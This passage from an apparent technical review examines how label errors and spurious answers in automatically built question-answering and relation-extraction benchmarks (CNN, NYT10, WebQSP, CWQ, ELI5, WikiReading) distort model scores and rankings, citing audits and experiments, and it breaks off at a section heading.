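| Coreference errors | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| **Unanswerable or nearly so** | **25** | **4** | **6** |
| **All items** | **100** | **74** | **66** |

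If the last 25 items count as noise, n is 0.25. The neural network has an accuracy of 93.3% on the answerable items and a guess rate of 16% on the noisy ones, so its overall score is 0.75 × 93.3% + 0.25 × 16% = 74%. The classifier's rates are 80% and 24%, which give 66%. The observed gap is therefore 8 points, while the gap on the answerable items is about 13. Weighting the answerable items by 0.75 reduces the 13 points to 10, and the classifier's higher guess rate removes another 2.

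Those 2 points come from only two items, so they could easily be due to chance. The 13-point figure is probably also too large. On the full CNN development set of 3,924 items, the network scored 72.5%, or 73.8% with a different numbering of the markers, and the classifier scored 67.1%. That is a gap of 5 to 7 points, compared with 8 in the sample. Assuming equal guess rates and a noise rate of 25%, the gap on answerable items would be about 7 to 9 points. Noise still hides part of the network's advantage, but less than the sample suggests.

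Chen and colleagues also concluded that systems had nearly reached the ceiling for this dataset. They expected the bad items to keep accuracy from rising much above 75%, apart from lucky guesses, and thought systems had little prospect of getting the final 20% of questions right. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival set of questions about CNN articles, cited their study for the view that the strongest models nearly matched humans.

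A perfect reader scores 75% plus a quarter of its guess rate, so the ceiling is 75% only for a system that never matches the answer key on a bad item. The network's guess rate of 16% would raise the ceiling to 79%. A combination of five networks had already scored 77.6% on the CNN test set.

Later results were well above that. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) reports 86.77% for RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, on a 100,000-example version of the CNN data. If a quarter of those items were bad, even a perfect reader would have to guess the expected answer on 47% of them to reach that score. Sampling error can explain some of this, since finding 25 bad items in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 34%. But even at 18%, a perfect reader would have to guess the expected answer on more than a quarter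 of the bad items, and RoBERTa, which probably isn't a perfect reader, would have to do so on more.

The likelier explanation is that a system could still answer many of the 25 items. Chen and colleagues called an item "ambiguous or very hard" if they thought a person could not confidently find the answer. But a system trained on hundreds of thousands of bullet points can learn which name an editor tends to put in a summary, and so pick the right one of three passengers more often than a person would. The classifier's results show that such clues exist. Its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.7% without the feature that counts how often a name occurs in the article, a count that ignores the question.

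### Correct predictions that lose marks

Most systems lose a mark on a bad CNN item, whether or not they read well. In relation extraction, one kind of error penalises good reading. If a knowledge base lacks a fact, the labelling program marks the sentences about it "no relation", and a system that finds the fact loses a mark. A system that overlooks the fact matches the key, so the weaker reader scores higher on these items.

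Such gaps are common. In *Active Testing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that more than 70% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth. They checked 400 random entity pairs from the test part of NYT10, the New York Times data that Riedel and colleagues built with Freebase, and found that 35 were wrongly labeled "no relation". One test sentence mentions "the town of Ramapo in Rockland County", but its automatic label is "no relation".

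Systems for this task return a list of facts ordered by confidence, and researchers usually report precision at K, the share of the first K facts that are correct. Held-out evaluation takes Freebase as the judge of what is correct. Li and colleagues compared it with human judgement for two systems:

| System | Judge | Top 100 | Top 200 | Top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCNN with attention | Freebase | 83% | 77% | 69% |
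| PCNN with attention | People | 93% | 92.5% | 91% |
| BGRU with attention | Freebase | 82% | 78.5% | 74.3% |
| BGRU with attention | People | 98% | 96% | 95% |

PCNN is a convolutional network that handles the text before, between and after the two names separately, and BGRU is a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. Their automatic scores, based on matches with Freebase, were 10 to 22 points too low. People accepted 273 of PCNN's first 300 facts, but only 207 matched Freebase, so at least 66 correct predictions had counted as errors. The automatic scores also ranked the models differently. In the top 100, PCNN was one point ahead of BGRU when scored against Freebase but five points behind when people judged the predictions.

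Human judges are expensive, and every new system produces a new list to check. Li and colleagues therefore proposed active testing, which combines a few human labels with all the automatic ones:

1. People check a small set of entity pairs.
2. From this set, a program counts how often the automatic labels are right and learns, for each relation, how a system's confidence relates to the chance that its prediction is true.
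3. For each unchecked prediction, the program combines the automatic label and the confidence into a probability p that the prediction is correct.
4. It estimates precision at K by adding the number of checked predictions that are correct to the sum of p for the unchecked ones, and dividing by K.
5. It picks the next 20 pairs for people to check and returns to the second step, until the budget of 100 pairs runs out.

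For the fifth step, Li and colleagues showed that checking a prediction changes the estimate by 2p(1 − p)/K on average. This change is largest when p is one half, so the program sends people the most uncertain predictions to check. Random selection with the same budget gave estimates further from the human ones.

Active testing estimated PCNN's precision at 91.2%, 88.4% and 83.4%, which cut the errors from 10, 15.5 and 22 points to 1.8, 4.1 and 7.6. The estimate at K = 300 is still biased, at 7.6 points too low, although the method is described as unbiased in the paper's subtitle. The third step also assumes that, given the true label, the automatic label is independent of the system's confidence. A system trained on Freebase labels may well be confident where Freebase is wrong, which would violate this assumption.

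Li and colleagues re-scored eight systems this way. The ranking by precision at K stayed almost the same, except for two systems that used adversarial training or reinforcement learning to select their training examples. The ranking by the precision-recall curve, which tracks precision as a system returns more of the facts, was quite different from the automatic one.

### False credit, and both errors together

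Checking the other kind of label gives the opposite result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation*, had two annotators judge whether each of 9,955 New York Times sentences expressed the relation the program had assigned to it, with a third settling disagreements. Only 5,202 sentences (52%) did. The rate was 62% for one place containing another, but only 9% (34 of 383) for place of birth.

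The automatic key wrongly gives credit to a system that predicts the assigned relation for the other 48%. With human labels, the F1 scores of four systems trained on single sentences fell by about 14 to 16 points. For the recurrent network ATT-BLSTM, F1 fell from 60.2% to 45.9% because precision dropped from 72% to 45%, although recall rose slightly. F1 here combines precision and recall over relations, not over words as in question answering.

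The fall is consistent with the rise that Li and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues' annotators saw only sentences that already had a relation, so their labels could expose false credit but not facts missing from Freebase. The scores also cover different predictions, since precision at K counts only those a system ranks highest, which tend to belong to a few common relations. One system's top 50 covered only 5 of the 21 relations, whereas Zhu and colleagues averaged F1 over all 21.

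Gao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Manual Evaluation Matters*, checked the answer key of NYT10 for wrong and missing facts. They relabelled every test sentence that the key marked as having a relation, plus the 5,000 "no relation" sentences that a language model considered most likely to express one. Four annotators read each sentence without seeing the automatic label. Of the 9,744 relabelled sentences, 32% expressed no relation. In the automatic key, 69.1% of the facts were right, but the key contained only 33.9% of the facts that the annotators found. The automatic labels were wrong for 53% of the entity pairs. That rate does not apply to the full test set of more than 150,000 sentences, which is mostly "no relation", because the model had picked the "no relation" sentences most likely to be mislabelled.

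Gao and colleagues criticised the yes-or-no labels of Zhu and colleagues, which assume that a sentence expresses either the assigned relation or none. They found that many sentences express a different relation, so a system that names it correctly would still lose a mark.

| Study | System | F1, automatic labels | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CR-CNN, single sentences | 61.0 | 45.1 |
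| Zhu and colleagues | ATT-BLSTM, single sentences | 60.2 | 45.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | PCNN with attention | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | BERT | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | BGWA | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | RESIDE | 40.5 | 43.3 |

In the last four rows, missing facts had lowered scores more than false credit had raised them, so scores rose under the human labels. Part of the rise reflects a change in test items, because the automatic scores cover the whole test set and the human scores cover only the relabelled sentences. Comparing two systems on the same items avoids this problem. Among the most confident predictions, BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well above PCNN on the automatic labels but below it on the human labels. Gao and colleagues found that most of BERT's errors there were facts that Freebase contains but the text does not support. For example,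 BERT concluded from "Arthur Schnitzler wrote a story set in Vienna" that Schnitzler was born in Vienna. He was, so the automatic key gave credit for the answer even though the sentence does not support it.

Most changes in ranking were small. CR-CNN and ATT-BLSTM swapped places, but they were less than a point apart on either key. But RESIDE went from 3 points ahead of BGWA to nearly 11 behind. Gao and colleagues suspected that both systems relied too much on the types of the two entities, such as person or city, though that doesn't explain why RESIDE lost so much more. These results are a reason to distrust a lead of a point or two on an automatic key. A larger lead can also be false if one system can use clues that predict the key's mistakes.

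### Answer keys in 2025 and 2026

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve, because a system that gets nearly all the good items right loses most of its remaining marks on bad ones. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen older test sets on which leading models already scored highly. For most of the sets, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty questions or answers. The three reading-comprehension sets were among the worst. The researchers discarded between 41 and 86 of the 250 questions sampled from each as badly written, often because a question was too open-ended for anyone to list all the right answers. The models still made real mistakes on the cleaned samples, and the old scores had made these mistakes easy to dismiss as errors in the key.

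*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and leading models then scored 7.6 to 10.8 points higher overall and 30 to 40 points higher on the revised items. Because the gains were unequal, the gaps between models changed by up to about 3 points. The correction in *From Small to Large* (2026) was smaller. An AI auditor and a second reviewer rejected 125 medical questions, and without those questions all twelve models scored 2 to 3 points higher. The ranking changed only for two models that had been tied.

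Correcting errors in an answer key almost always raises scores, partly because auditors tend to check answers that were marked wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 148 of 152 audited failures on three physics sets to errors in the benchmark or the grading. An audit of failures can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it can't find wrong answers that were marked correct.

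Checking one group of models' answers more than another's can also distort a comparison. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), DeepSeek models trailed Qwen models by 7.9 points on mathematics problems under mechanical scoring, but led by 6 points after selected answers were checked again. The reversal shows that the comparison depends on the scoring procedure. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's models are better, because the second check covered 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 Qwen answers.

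*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured how label errors both raise and lower scores on a set of difficult images. Correcting the labels turned 26% of the best model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors. Because its original accuracy was 62.5%, these changes nearly canceled out, and it gained less than 2 points. Under a more lenient rule that also accepted the original labels, the model kept credit for answers that matched a wrong label and gained 8 points.

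## How models learn to reproduce spurious answers

A model can score points by reproducing a mistake that the collection program made in both the training and the test questions, as with the length of a rugby match. How often this happens depends on how regular the program's mistakes are and on what the model can use to predict them.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a search engine's answer box gives the length of the match for 70% of questions about how long half time lasts, and the length of the break for the other 30%. A model trained on this data that always gives the most likely answer will give the length of the match every time. It will agree with 70% of the test keys, though all its answers are wrong. If the proportions were reversed, the model would always give the length of the break and be marked wrong on 30% of the questions. So a model that returns its single best guess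 reproduces an error only where the error is more common than the right answer among questions the model treats as similar. A dataset with a low noise rate can still contain such groups of questions, and a model that distinguishes questions more finely will reproduce the errors in more of them.

Random errors don't cluster around particular wrong answers. If a program replaced answers with randomly chosen strings, nearly all the wrong answers would differ from one another, so the right answer would remain the most common even if the errors outnumbered it.

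Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, introduced random errors into the training answers of five datasets. In 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training examples, they replaced the answer with a random string of the same length from the same passage that did not overlap with the original. They then trained BERT on the altered data and scored it on the answerable questions in the original test data. The datasets included Natural Questions, which pairs queries from Google's search logs with answers that crowdworkers found in Wikipedia, and QuAC, which contains questions that one crowdworker asked another about an article.

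| Dataset | F1, original labels | 10% random | 50% random | 90% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 32.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 36.6 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Sen and Saffari called the SQuAD and Natural Questions results suspicious. They argued that random strings can't carry a signal, so some of the test questions must be answerable without reading comprehension. That may be true, but the remaining correct labels could also explain the result. With 90% of the labels randomised, SQuAD still has something like 8,000 or 9,000 correct training examples, and the errors in the rest cancel out. A pretrained model could learn a fair amount from those correct examples.

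The fall in TriviaQA's score to exactly 0.0 is harder to explain. The dataset's labels were already noisy, and its passages average 746 words against 120 for SQuAD, so each contains many more possible wrong answers. Scores fell least on the datasets with short passages. The 0.0 also suggests that the model stopped answering, because a model that picked random strings would have scored slightly above zero by luck. Sen and Saffari did not add noise to training questions that had no answer in their passage, so at 90% noise "no answer" was probably the only reliable label left.

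The experiment measures how much a model depends on its labels. It can't show what a model learns from systematic errors, because the random strings had no pattern to learn and didn't appear in the test key, so they could only lower scores. To study systematic errors, someone would have to corrupt the training and test answers by the same rule, then score the model against both the corrupted key and the clean one.

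### Larger models and repeated errors

The closest thing to that experiment comes from image classification. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that were implausible given a trained model's predictions, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged item (or a sample, for the two largest sets). About half of the flagged labels were wrong. By this count, at least 3.3% of the labels in an average test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of 50 million doodles. The errors were mostly systematic, such as labeling a tiger as a cheetah.

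Northcutt and colleagues then scored models on the mislabelled images against both the original and the corrected labels. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected ones. The models had learned from the training images how labels tend to go wrong; they could not have memorised the test labels, because they had never seen the test images. This fits the argument about pockets, since a larger model can pick out narrower groups of images in which the wrong label is the usual one.

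Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked until the researchers raised the share of mislabelled images above its real level. On ImageNet, a 6% rise was enough for the small network ResNet-18 to beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. This reversal is unlikely to be a side effect of how the images were chosen, because a ResNet-50 had proposed the corrections that the crowdworkers confirmed, which should have favoured ResNet-50.

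The comparison covers image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, whereas question answering has no such list. It also covers models trained on the dataset. Many systems in 2025 and 2026 answer benchmark questions without training on that benchmark. They can reproduce its errors only if the test questions were in their pretraining text or if they draw on the same source as the answer key.

### The cues a model can use

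A model can learn to repeat a labeling program's errors only if something in the question or document predicts them. The simplest cue is the question word. *Contrastive Distant Supervision for Debiased and Denoised Machine Reading Comprehension* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "When did Apple iPhone 14 come out?", with the answer 2022. A program that labels every passage containing "2022" as a source of the answer will include one about Apple's financial results for 2022 and one about the release of iOS 16, though neither says when the phone came out. Both passages, like the correct one, pair a "when" question with a date, and a model can learn that pairing and ignore the rest.

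This shortcut works surprisingly well on real test sets. Sen and Saffari wrote an untrained program that returned the first person in the passage if the question began with "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". Its F1 was 25.2 on TriviaQA and 35.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 58.7 and 73.5 for BERT.

Position is another cue. Each question in the Children's Book Test, from 2016, consists of 20 sentences from a story followed by a 21st with a word missing. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, gave a neural network only the last of the 20 sentences. It filled in missing names with 22.8% accuracy, compared with 22.6% when given all 20. For common nouns, removing the other 19 sentences lowered accuracy from 31.6% to 24.8%.

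To see whether BERT relied on position, Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of each test passage. F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD, but from 58.7 to 38.7 on TriviaQA. A Wikipedia article usually identifies its subject in the opening sentences, so a model trained on TriviaQA may have learned to favour early mentions. But shuffling also separates pronouns from the names they refer to, which does more damage in long passages, so the test can't isolate the effect of position.

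The frequency of a string can predict errors because an answer-string filter keeps a wrong answer only if the string occurs in the document, and common strings are the most likely to occur. Who-did-What, a dataset built from pairs of news articles on the same event, leaves out several questions because a system could get them right by choosing the name that appeared first or most often.

Word overlap between the question and a sentence is probably the most dangerous cue, since search engines use it too, as in Google's answer about dried red grapes. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) found the sentence in each passage that shared the most words with the question. That sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of the questions in SQuAD, but only 20.5% in the checked part of TriviaQA. BiDAF, a neural reader from 2017, did much better on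 both datasets when the answer was in that sentence. On TriviaQA, its exact match was 58.0% for those questions and 40.4% for the others.

The same habit makes models answer when they shouldn't. Sen and Saffari tested five BERT models on questions that the passage did not answer. The more words a question shared with its passage, the fewer models identified it as unanswerable.

Lastly, a model can remember the answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reproduces counts from a study of overlap between the training and test parts of question sets that come without documents:

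| Dataset | Test answers also in training | Test questions also in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

Answers shared between the training and test sets are not a fault in themselves, since "France" is the answer to many questions, but shared questions are more serious. If the training and test copies of a question have the same wrong answer, a model can score by memorizing it. Even random errors can raise scores this way if both copies inherited the same error. Splitting the questions at random does not prevent this when a collection contains the same question in several wordings.

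### Removing the question or the document

Withholding something a reader would need is a direct way to test how well a model can do with such cues. Kaushik and Lipton trained neural networks on altered versions of several datasets. For the document-only version, they made the questions useless by attaching them to the wrong documents. For the question-only version, they replaced the document with gibberish and put the possible answers in random places. They scored SQuAD by exact match and the other datasets by how often the network chose the right candidate.

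| Dataset | Question and document | Question only | Document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| SQuAD | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

Who-did-What has 3.5 candidate answers per question on average, so random guessing would score about 29%. A network that never saw the right question scored 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that it had memorised facts about particular people, because the dataset keeps their real names. They judged the CNN data, which replaces names with markers, to have the most carefully designed questions of the fill-in-the-blank sets they tested.

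The document-only result on CNN bears on the guess rate as well as on how much the question matters. An average CNN article contains 26 names, so blind guessing would get about 4%, but a network weaker than RoBERTa got 38.3% from the document alone. RoBERTa's score on CNN seemed to require an implausibly high guess rate, 47% even if it answered every good item correctly. The weaker network's result makes that rate look less implausible, although its 38.3% includes the good items, where the answer may be easier to guess.

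Kaushik and Lipton thought fill-in-the-blank datasets were especially prone to such weaknesses because a program generates them, and researchers can publish them without spending many hours examining the results.

Sen and Saffari trained BERT on intact data and corrupted only the test questions. On TriviaQA, its F1 fell from 58.7 to 31.8 when it saw only the first word of each question, and to 30.4 when it saw no question. On Natural Questions, it scored 50.3 with only the first word and 73.5 with the full question. Some of these scores come from correctly declining to answer, since the test sets included questions with no answer in the passage. This explains why BERT did better on SQuAD with no question (49.5) than with the first word (22.8). It also explains why 49.5 is so far above the F1 of 14.8 that Kaushik and Lipton got from the document alone on the first version of SQuAD, in which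 every question has an answer.

WikiHop questions are Wikidata entries with a blank, such as "country of citizenship" followed by "Henry VI of England". When Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first token of each question, which names the property, exact match fell from 43.8% to 42.0%, so the system was hardly using the name of the person or place that the question was about. The same change on SQuAD cut exact match from 67.9% to 7.0%.

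They also checked whether questions were solvable. They called a question easy if the system got some credit from its first two tokens alone, or if the answer was in the sentence most like the question. They then read 30 easy WikiHop questions and judged that the documents did not reasonably give the answer for 10 of them. The system, BiDAF, had an average F1 of 71.1 on the same 30. Full marks on the other 20 would have given an average of only 66.7, so it must have got credit for some of the 10 judged unsolvable. The rate of such credit over the whole dataset is surely lower, because the definition of "easy" favours questions on which the system had already done well.

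### Answers that ignore the retrieved text

In the cases so far, the document at least contained the answer string. ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", doesn't guarantee this. People answered from their own knowledge, and a system later retrieves Wikipedia passages to go with the question. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that retrieved seven passages and used a language model trained on 272,634 Reddit questions to write an answer from them. It topped the public leaderboard in April 2021.

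They then replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia when the system was answering, without retraining it. Its score on ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, fell from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges comparing the answers blind preferred the one written from retrieved passages 40% of the time and the one written from random passages 33% of the time. With a setting that made the wording more varied, they slightly preferred the random version, 37% to 31%. The answers written from random passages shared almost as many words with the retrieved passages (51.2%) as the answers written from the retrieved passages did (52.3%).

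Krishna and colleagues offered two possible reasons. One is that the Reddit answers diverge from the passages, so training does little to teach the model to use them. The other is that the model can reproduce stored answers to similar training questions without using Wikipedia. Their human study found that at least 81% of the validation questions were paraphrased in the training set, even though ELI5's creators had tried to remove duplicates by comparing vocabulary. Copying the best training answer to a similar question got a ROUGE-L of 27.4, higher than the system's own score.

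The score did not reveal this. A random training-set answer on an unrelated subject could beat published systems on ROUGE-L. The system also scored higher than the human-written reference answers, yet judges preferred the human answers 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. To account for evidence, the leaderboard's main score gave no credit unless the top retrieved article was one that annotators had marked as relevant. But that checks only whether the system found the article, so swapping in random text after retrieval would not change this part of the score.

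ELI5 has no short answers to match, so it has no spurious answers in the strict sense. But like a distantly supervised set, its training data paired answers with documents that do not support them, and the model learned to write answers without using the documents.

### Scores above the audited share of correct answers

If models reproduce errors in the answer key, their scores can exceed the share of items that are correct. WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions over the Freebase knowledge graph, seem to show this clearly. Zhang and colleagues accepted 52% of the WebQSP pairs and 49.3% of the CWQ pairs in their audit, but recent systems score far higher.

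*DAMR* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches Freebase step by step, starting from the person, place or thing named in the question. At each step GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI language model, proposes which relations to follow, and a small trained network scores the resulting paths. *TRACE* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses GPT-4.1 to choose relations, and guides it with summaries of earlier searches. Both papers report Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's top answer is in the answer key, and F1, which compares the system's full list of answers with the key's.

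| System | WebQSP, Hits@1 | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, Hits@1 | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no graph | 66.8 | not given | 39.9 | not given |
| ChatGPT, reasoning in steps, no graph | 75.6 | not given | 48.9 | not given |
| TRACE | 91.6 | 81.7 | 76.9 | 72.9 |
| DAMR without the trained network | 91.2 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| DAMR | 94.0 | 81.7 | 78.0 | 75.1 |

The formula for observed accuracy shows how often a model would have to guess the key's answer on bad pairs to reach these scores. If 52% of the WebQSP pairs are good, DAMR must match the key on at least (94.0 − 52) / 48 = 87.5% of the rest, even if it gets every good pair right. On CWQ the minimum is 57%. The audit of WebQSP covered only 100 pairs, so the true share of good pairs could be as high as 62%, but that would lower the minimum only to 84%.

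These systems appear to reproduce most of the errors in the answer key. However, a model learning mistakes is only one of three possible explanations for the gap.

DAMR does learn from the answer key, through a small network trained on paths in Freebase. A path counts as correct if it leads from the subject of the question to an answer in the key within a few steps. This is distant supervision applied to paths instead of sentences. When the key is wrong, the network learns a path to the wrong answer. But when Wang and colleagues ran DAMR without this network, Hits@1 fell by only 2.8 points on WebQSP and 3.7 on CWQ. According to its paper, TRACE has no component that trains on the key, and it scores nearly as high as DAMR. Learning from the training answers can therefore account for only a few of the 42 excess points on WebQSP.

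Systems can also reproduce these errors because they search the database that the answers came from. In one DAMR example, the WebQSP question "Where does greek language come from?" has the answer "Attic Group". Attic was the dialect of ancient Athens. DAMR followed Freebase's link from the language to its parent group and matched the answer key. Four language models without the graph gave answers such as the Indo-European family, which is what most reference books would say, and the paper counts them as wrong. Systems can reproduce outdated answers in the same way. The key names Lamar Odom as Khloé Kardashian's husband, although they divorced in 2016, the year Freebase closed. A system that reads the same frozen data will probably name him too. Strictly, this is copying from a shared source rather than learning, but it also raises the guess rate.

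A more lenient scoring rule could also produce part of the gap. Hits@1 needs only one match, and some answer lists are long. For "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?", the WebQSP key has 153 entries, 94 of them distinct. F1 is stricter because it penalises both missing and extra answers. Using F1 lowers DAMR's WebQSP score from 94.0 to 81.7, which removes 12 of the 42 excess points. On CWQ it removes only 3 of 29. Even under F1, a system that returned the whole Darwin list would get full marks.

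The remaining explanation is that the audit was stricter than the metric. Zhang and colleagues rejected pairs for faults in the question as well as in the answer. They objected to the Darwin question because he wrote many books, but anyone who answers it with *On the Origin of Species* matches the answer key and should be marked correct. Such an item is a fault in the dataset, though a good system shouldn't fail on it. The paper gives only one overall rate for each dataset, so it isn't possible to tell how many of the 48 rejected WebQSP pairs were like this.

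ChatGPT's results suggest that many of the rejected pairs have an answer that a well-informed person would give. With no access to Freebase and no reason to say "Attic Group", ChatGPT still got 75.6% on WebQSP when it reasoned in steps, 24 points above the share of pairs that passed the audit. It may have seen some of the questions in its training text, since WebQSP had been public for years, but the first explanation is simpler.

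On CWQ, by contrast, ChatGPT scored 48.9% when reasoning in steps, which is no higher than the 49.3% of pairs that passed the audit. Only the systems that search the graph exceed that share by a wide margin. Much of their advantage must come from finding correct answers, because CWQ asks about obscure combinations of facts that a language model is unlikely to remember. But a system can't score above 49.3% unless it also matches the key on pairs that the auditors rejected, and the most likely cause of those matches is the shared database. So strict auditing probably explains most of the excess on WebQSP, while copied errors probably matter more on CWQ. This is an inference from a few scores, and the excess itself is not a reliable estimate of how many errors the systems reproduce.

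The DAMR figures are hard to interpret for two further reasons. The figures come from 1,000 sampled questions per dataset, a different sample from the audit's. The published pseudocode also stops a search after a set number of steps "or until a correct answer is reached", but does not specify how the program would identify a correct answer at test time. If the program used the answer key, the scores would be too high for a reason unrelated to noise.

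Exact match, by contrast, lowers scores by rejecting correct answers that are worded differently, such as "George Raymond Richard Martin" where the key has "George R. R. Martin". On KGQAGen-10k, the cleaner set that Zhang and colleagues built, GPT-4.1's Hits@1 rose from 50.1% to 60.0% when a second language model judged whether near misses meant the same thing as the key. A system's real accuracy on the good pairs may therefore be higher than its exact-match score, and the strict metric also reduces the credit it gets for reproducing bad answers.

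Older systems did much worse on the cleaner KGQAGen-10k than on WebQSP. Two systems from 2023 show the drop. RoG, which uses a language model trained to follow paths in a graph, fell from 80.8% to 21.3%, and ToG, which has a language model explore the graph, fell from 81.9% to 52.6%. This would be expected if the WebQSP scores depended on the systems making the same errors as the answer key, but the new questions are also longer, require at least two steps of reasoning and use Wikidata instead of Freebase. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the facts needed for each question, it got 89.6%, so most of the difficulty lay in finding those facts. A better test would be to run the systems on the 48 rejected WebQSP pairs and check by hand which of the answers that match the key are also right.

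## Sentence-selection scores that count any sentence containing the answer

Exact match and F1 compare predicted answers with reference answers, so a system that also selects a sentence as evidence needs a separate score. In automatically collected data, nobody has marked which sentence supports each answer. Researchers therefore usually use a proxy metric, a substitute for the score they can't compute, which counts a selected sentence as correct if it contains the answer string. The paper that introduced WikiSuggest is useful for studying this metric because it reports both the metric and answer accuracy for the same systems.

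### A selector and an answer generator

Choi, Polosukhin and colleagues described a system that picks a sentence and then writes an answer from it in *Hierarchical Question Answering for Long Documents* (2016). The revised version, *Coarse-to-Fine Question Answering for Long Documents* (2017), has the same kinds of model but different selection scores. Their main aim was speed. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, which is slow on an article of several thousand words, so earlier systems read only the beginning. The comparison system, BASE, stopped after 300 tokens. In Choi and colleagues' system, a fast selector looks at the first 35 sentences, cut to 35 tokens each, and a slow generator reads only the one or two sentences that the selector picks. Their system processed documents 3.5 to 6.7 times as fast as BASE.

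The simplest selector ignores word order. It represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and computes a probability for each sentence in three steps:

1. It averages the vectors of the question's words, does the same for the sentence's words, and joins the two averages into one vector h.
2. It computes a score u = v · ReLU(W h), where training sets the matrix W and the vector v, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
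3. It turns the scores into probabilities: p(sentence) = exp(u) / the sum of exp(u) over all the sentences.

Choi and colleagues call this the bag-of-words selector. They also tried two others. One scores seven-token chunks and sums the chunk probabilities in each sentence, and the other is a convolutional network that responds to short runs of words. All three selectors receive the sentence's position in the article, so they can learn to favour early sentences whatever the question is.

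The generator is a recurrent network that takes the question and the chosen sentence as input and generates the answer word by word. It can generate words that are not in the sentence, as WikiReading requires, but this also lets it produce answers memorized from its training data.

### Training without evidence labels

In the pipeline method, a program labels one sentence in each article as the target. This is the proxy gold sentence, the sentence treated as correct because it is the first to contain the answer string. If no sentence contains the string, the program takes the first sentence of the article. The selector learns to choose the target s* and the generator learns to produce the key's answer y* from it, so training maximises

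log p(s* | question, document) + log p(y* | s*, question)

At test time, the generator gets the sentence the selector scores highest. Choi and colleagues also tried training on all the sentences that contain the answer string, but this worked no better than training on only the first.

The second method uses REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm for learning from rewards. The selector samples a sentence according to its probabilities, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the generator then gives to the key's answer. Training maximises the expected reward, the sum over all sentences of p(s) × log p(y* | s, question). Take the WikiSuggest question about deaths in the Joplin tornado, whose answer is "158 people". Suppose the generator gives that answer a probability of 0.6 after reading the sentence with the death toll and 0.01 after reading the article's opening sentence. The rewards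 are then about −0.5 and −4.6, so training shifts probability towards the sentence with the death toll.

The reward does not depend on whether the sentence contains the answer string, which is an advantage over the pipeline. It still depends on the answer key, so if the key is wrong, the selector learns to prefer whichever sentence best leads the generator to the wrong answer.

Learning from random draws is unstable, so Choi and colleagues also trained the REINFORCE selectors partly on the pipeline's proxy gold sentences, which they phased out. In training epoch e, they used a proxy gold sentence with probability 0.8^e, which is about a half after three epochs and a tenth after ten.

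The third method, soft attention, blends all the sentences into one instead of selecting one. It averages their first words, then their second words and so on, weighting each sentence by its probability. This allows ordinary gradient training, but the generator's input is a mixture rather than an actual sentence. To give this method a selection score, Choi and colleagues treated the sentence with the largest weight as the selected sentence.

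One added reference point always selects the first sentence. The other, the oracle, uses the answer key to find the proxy gold sentence, even at test time.

The full WikiReading data was a poor test of sentence selection. The median article has nine sentences, and when the answer string appears, it is in the first sentence three times out of four. Always taking the first sentence gave 71.0% answer accuracy, and the oracle gave only 74.6%, less than BASE's 75.6%. Choi and colleagues therefore made a harder subset, WikiReading Long. They dropped articles with fewer than ten sentences and kept only the properties on which the best earlier model had been right less than 60% of the time. This left 1.97 million examples and 239 properties. The second rule probably also favored properties that the articles seldom mention, since models do badly on those.

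### One set of choices, two denominators

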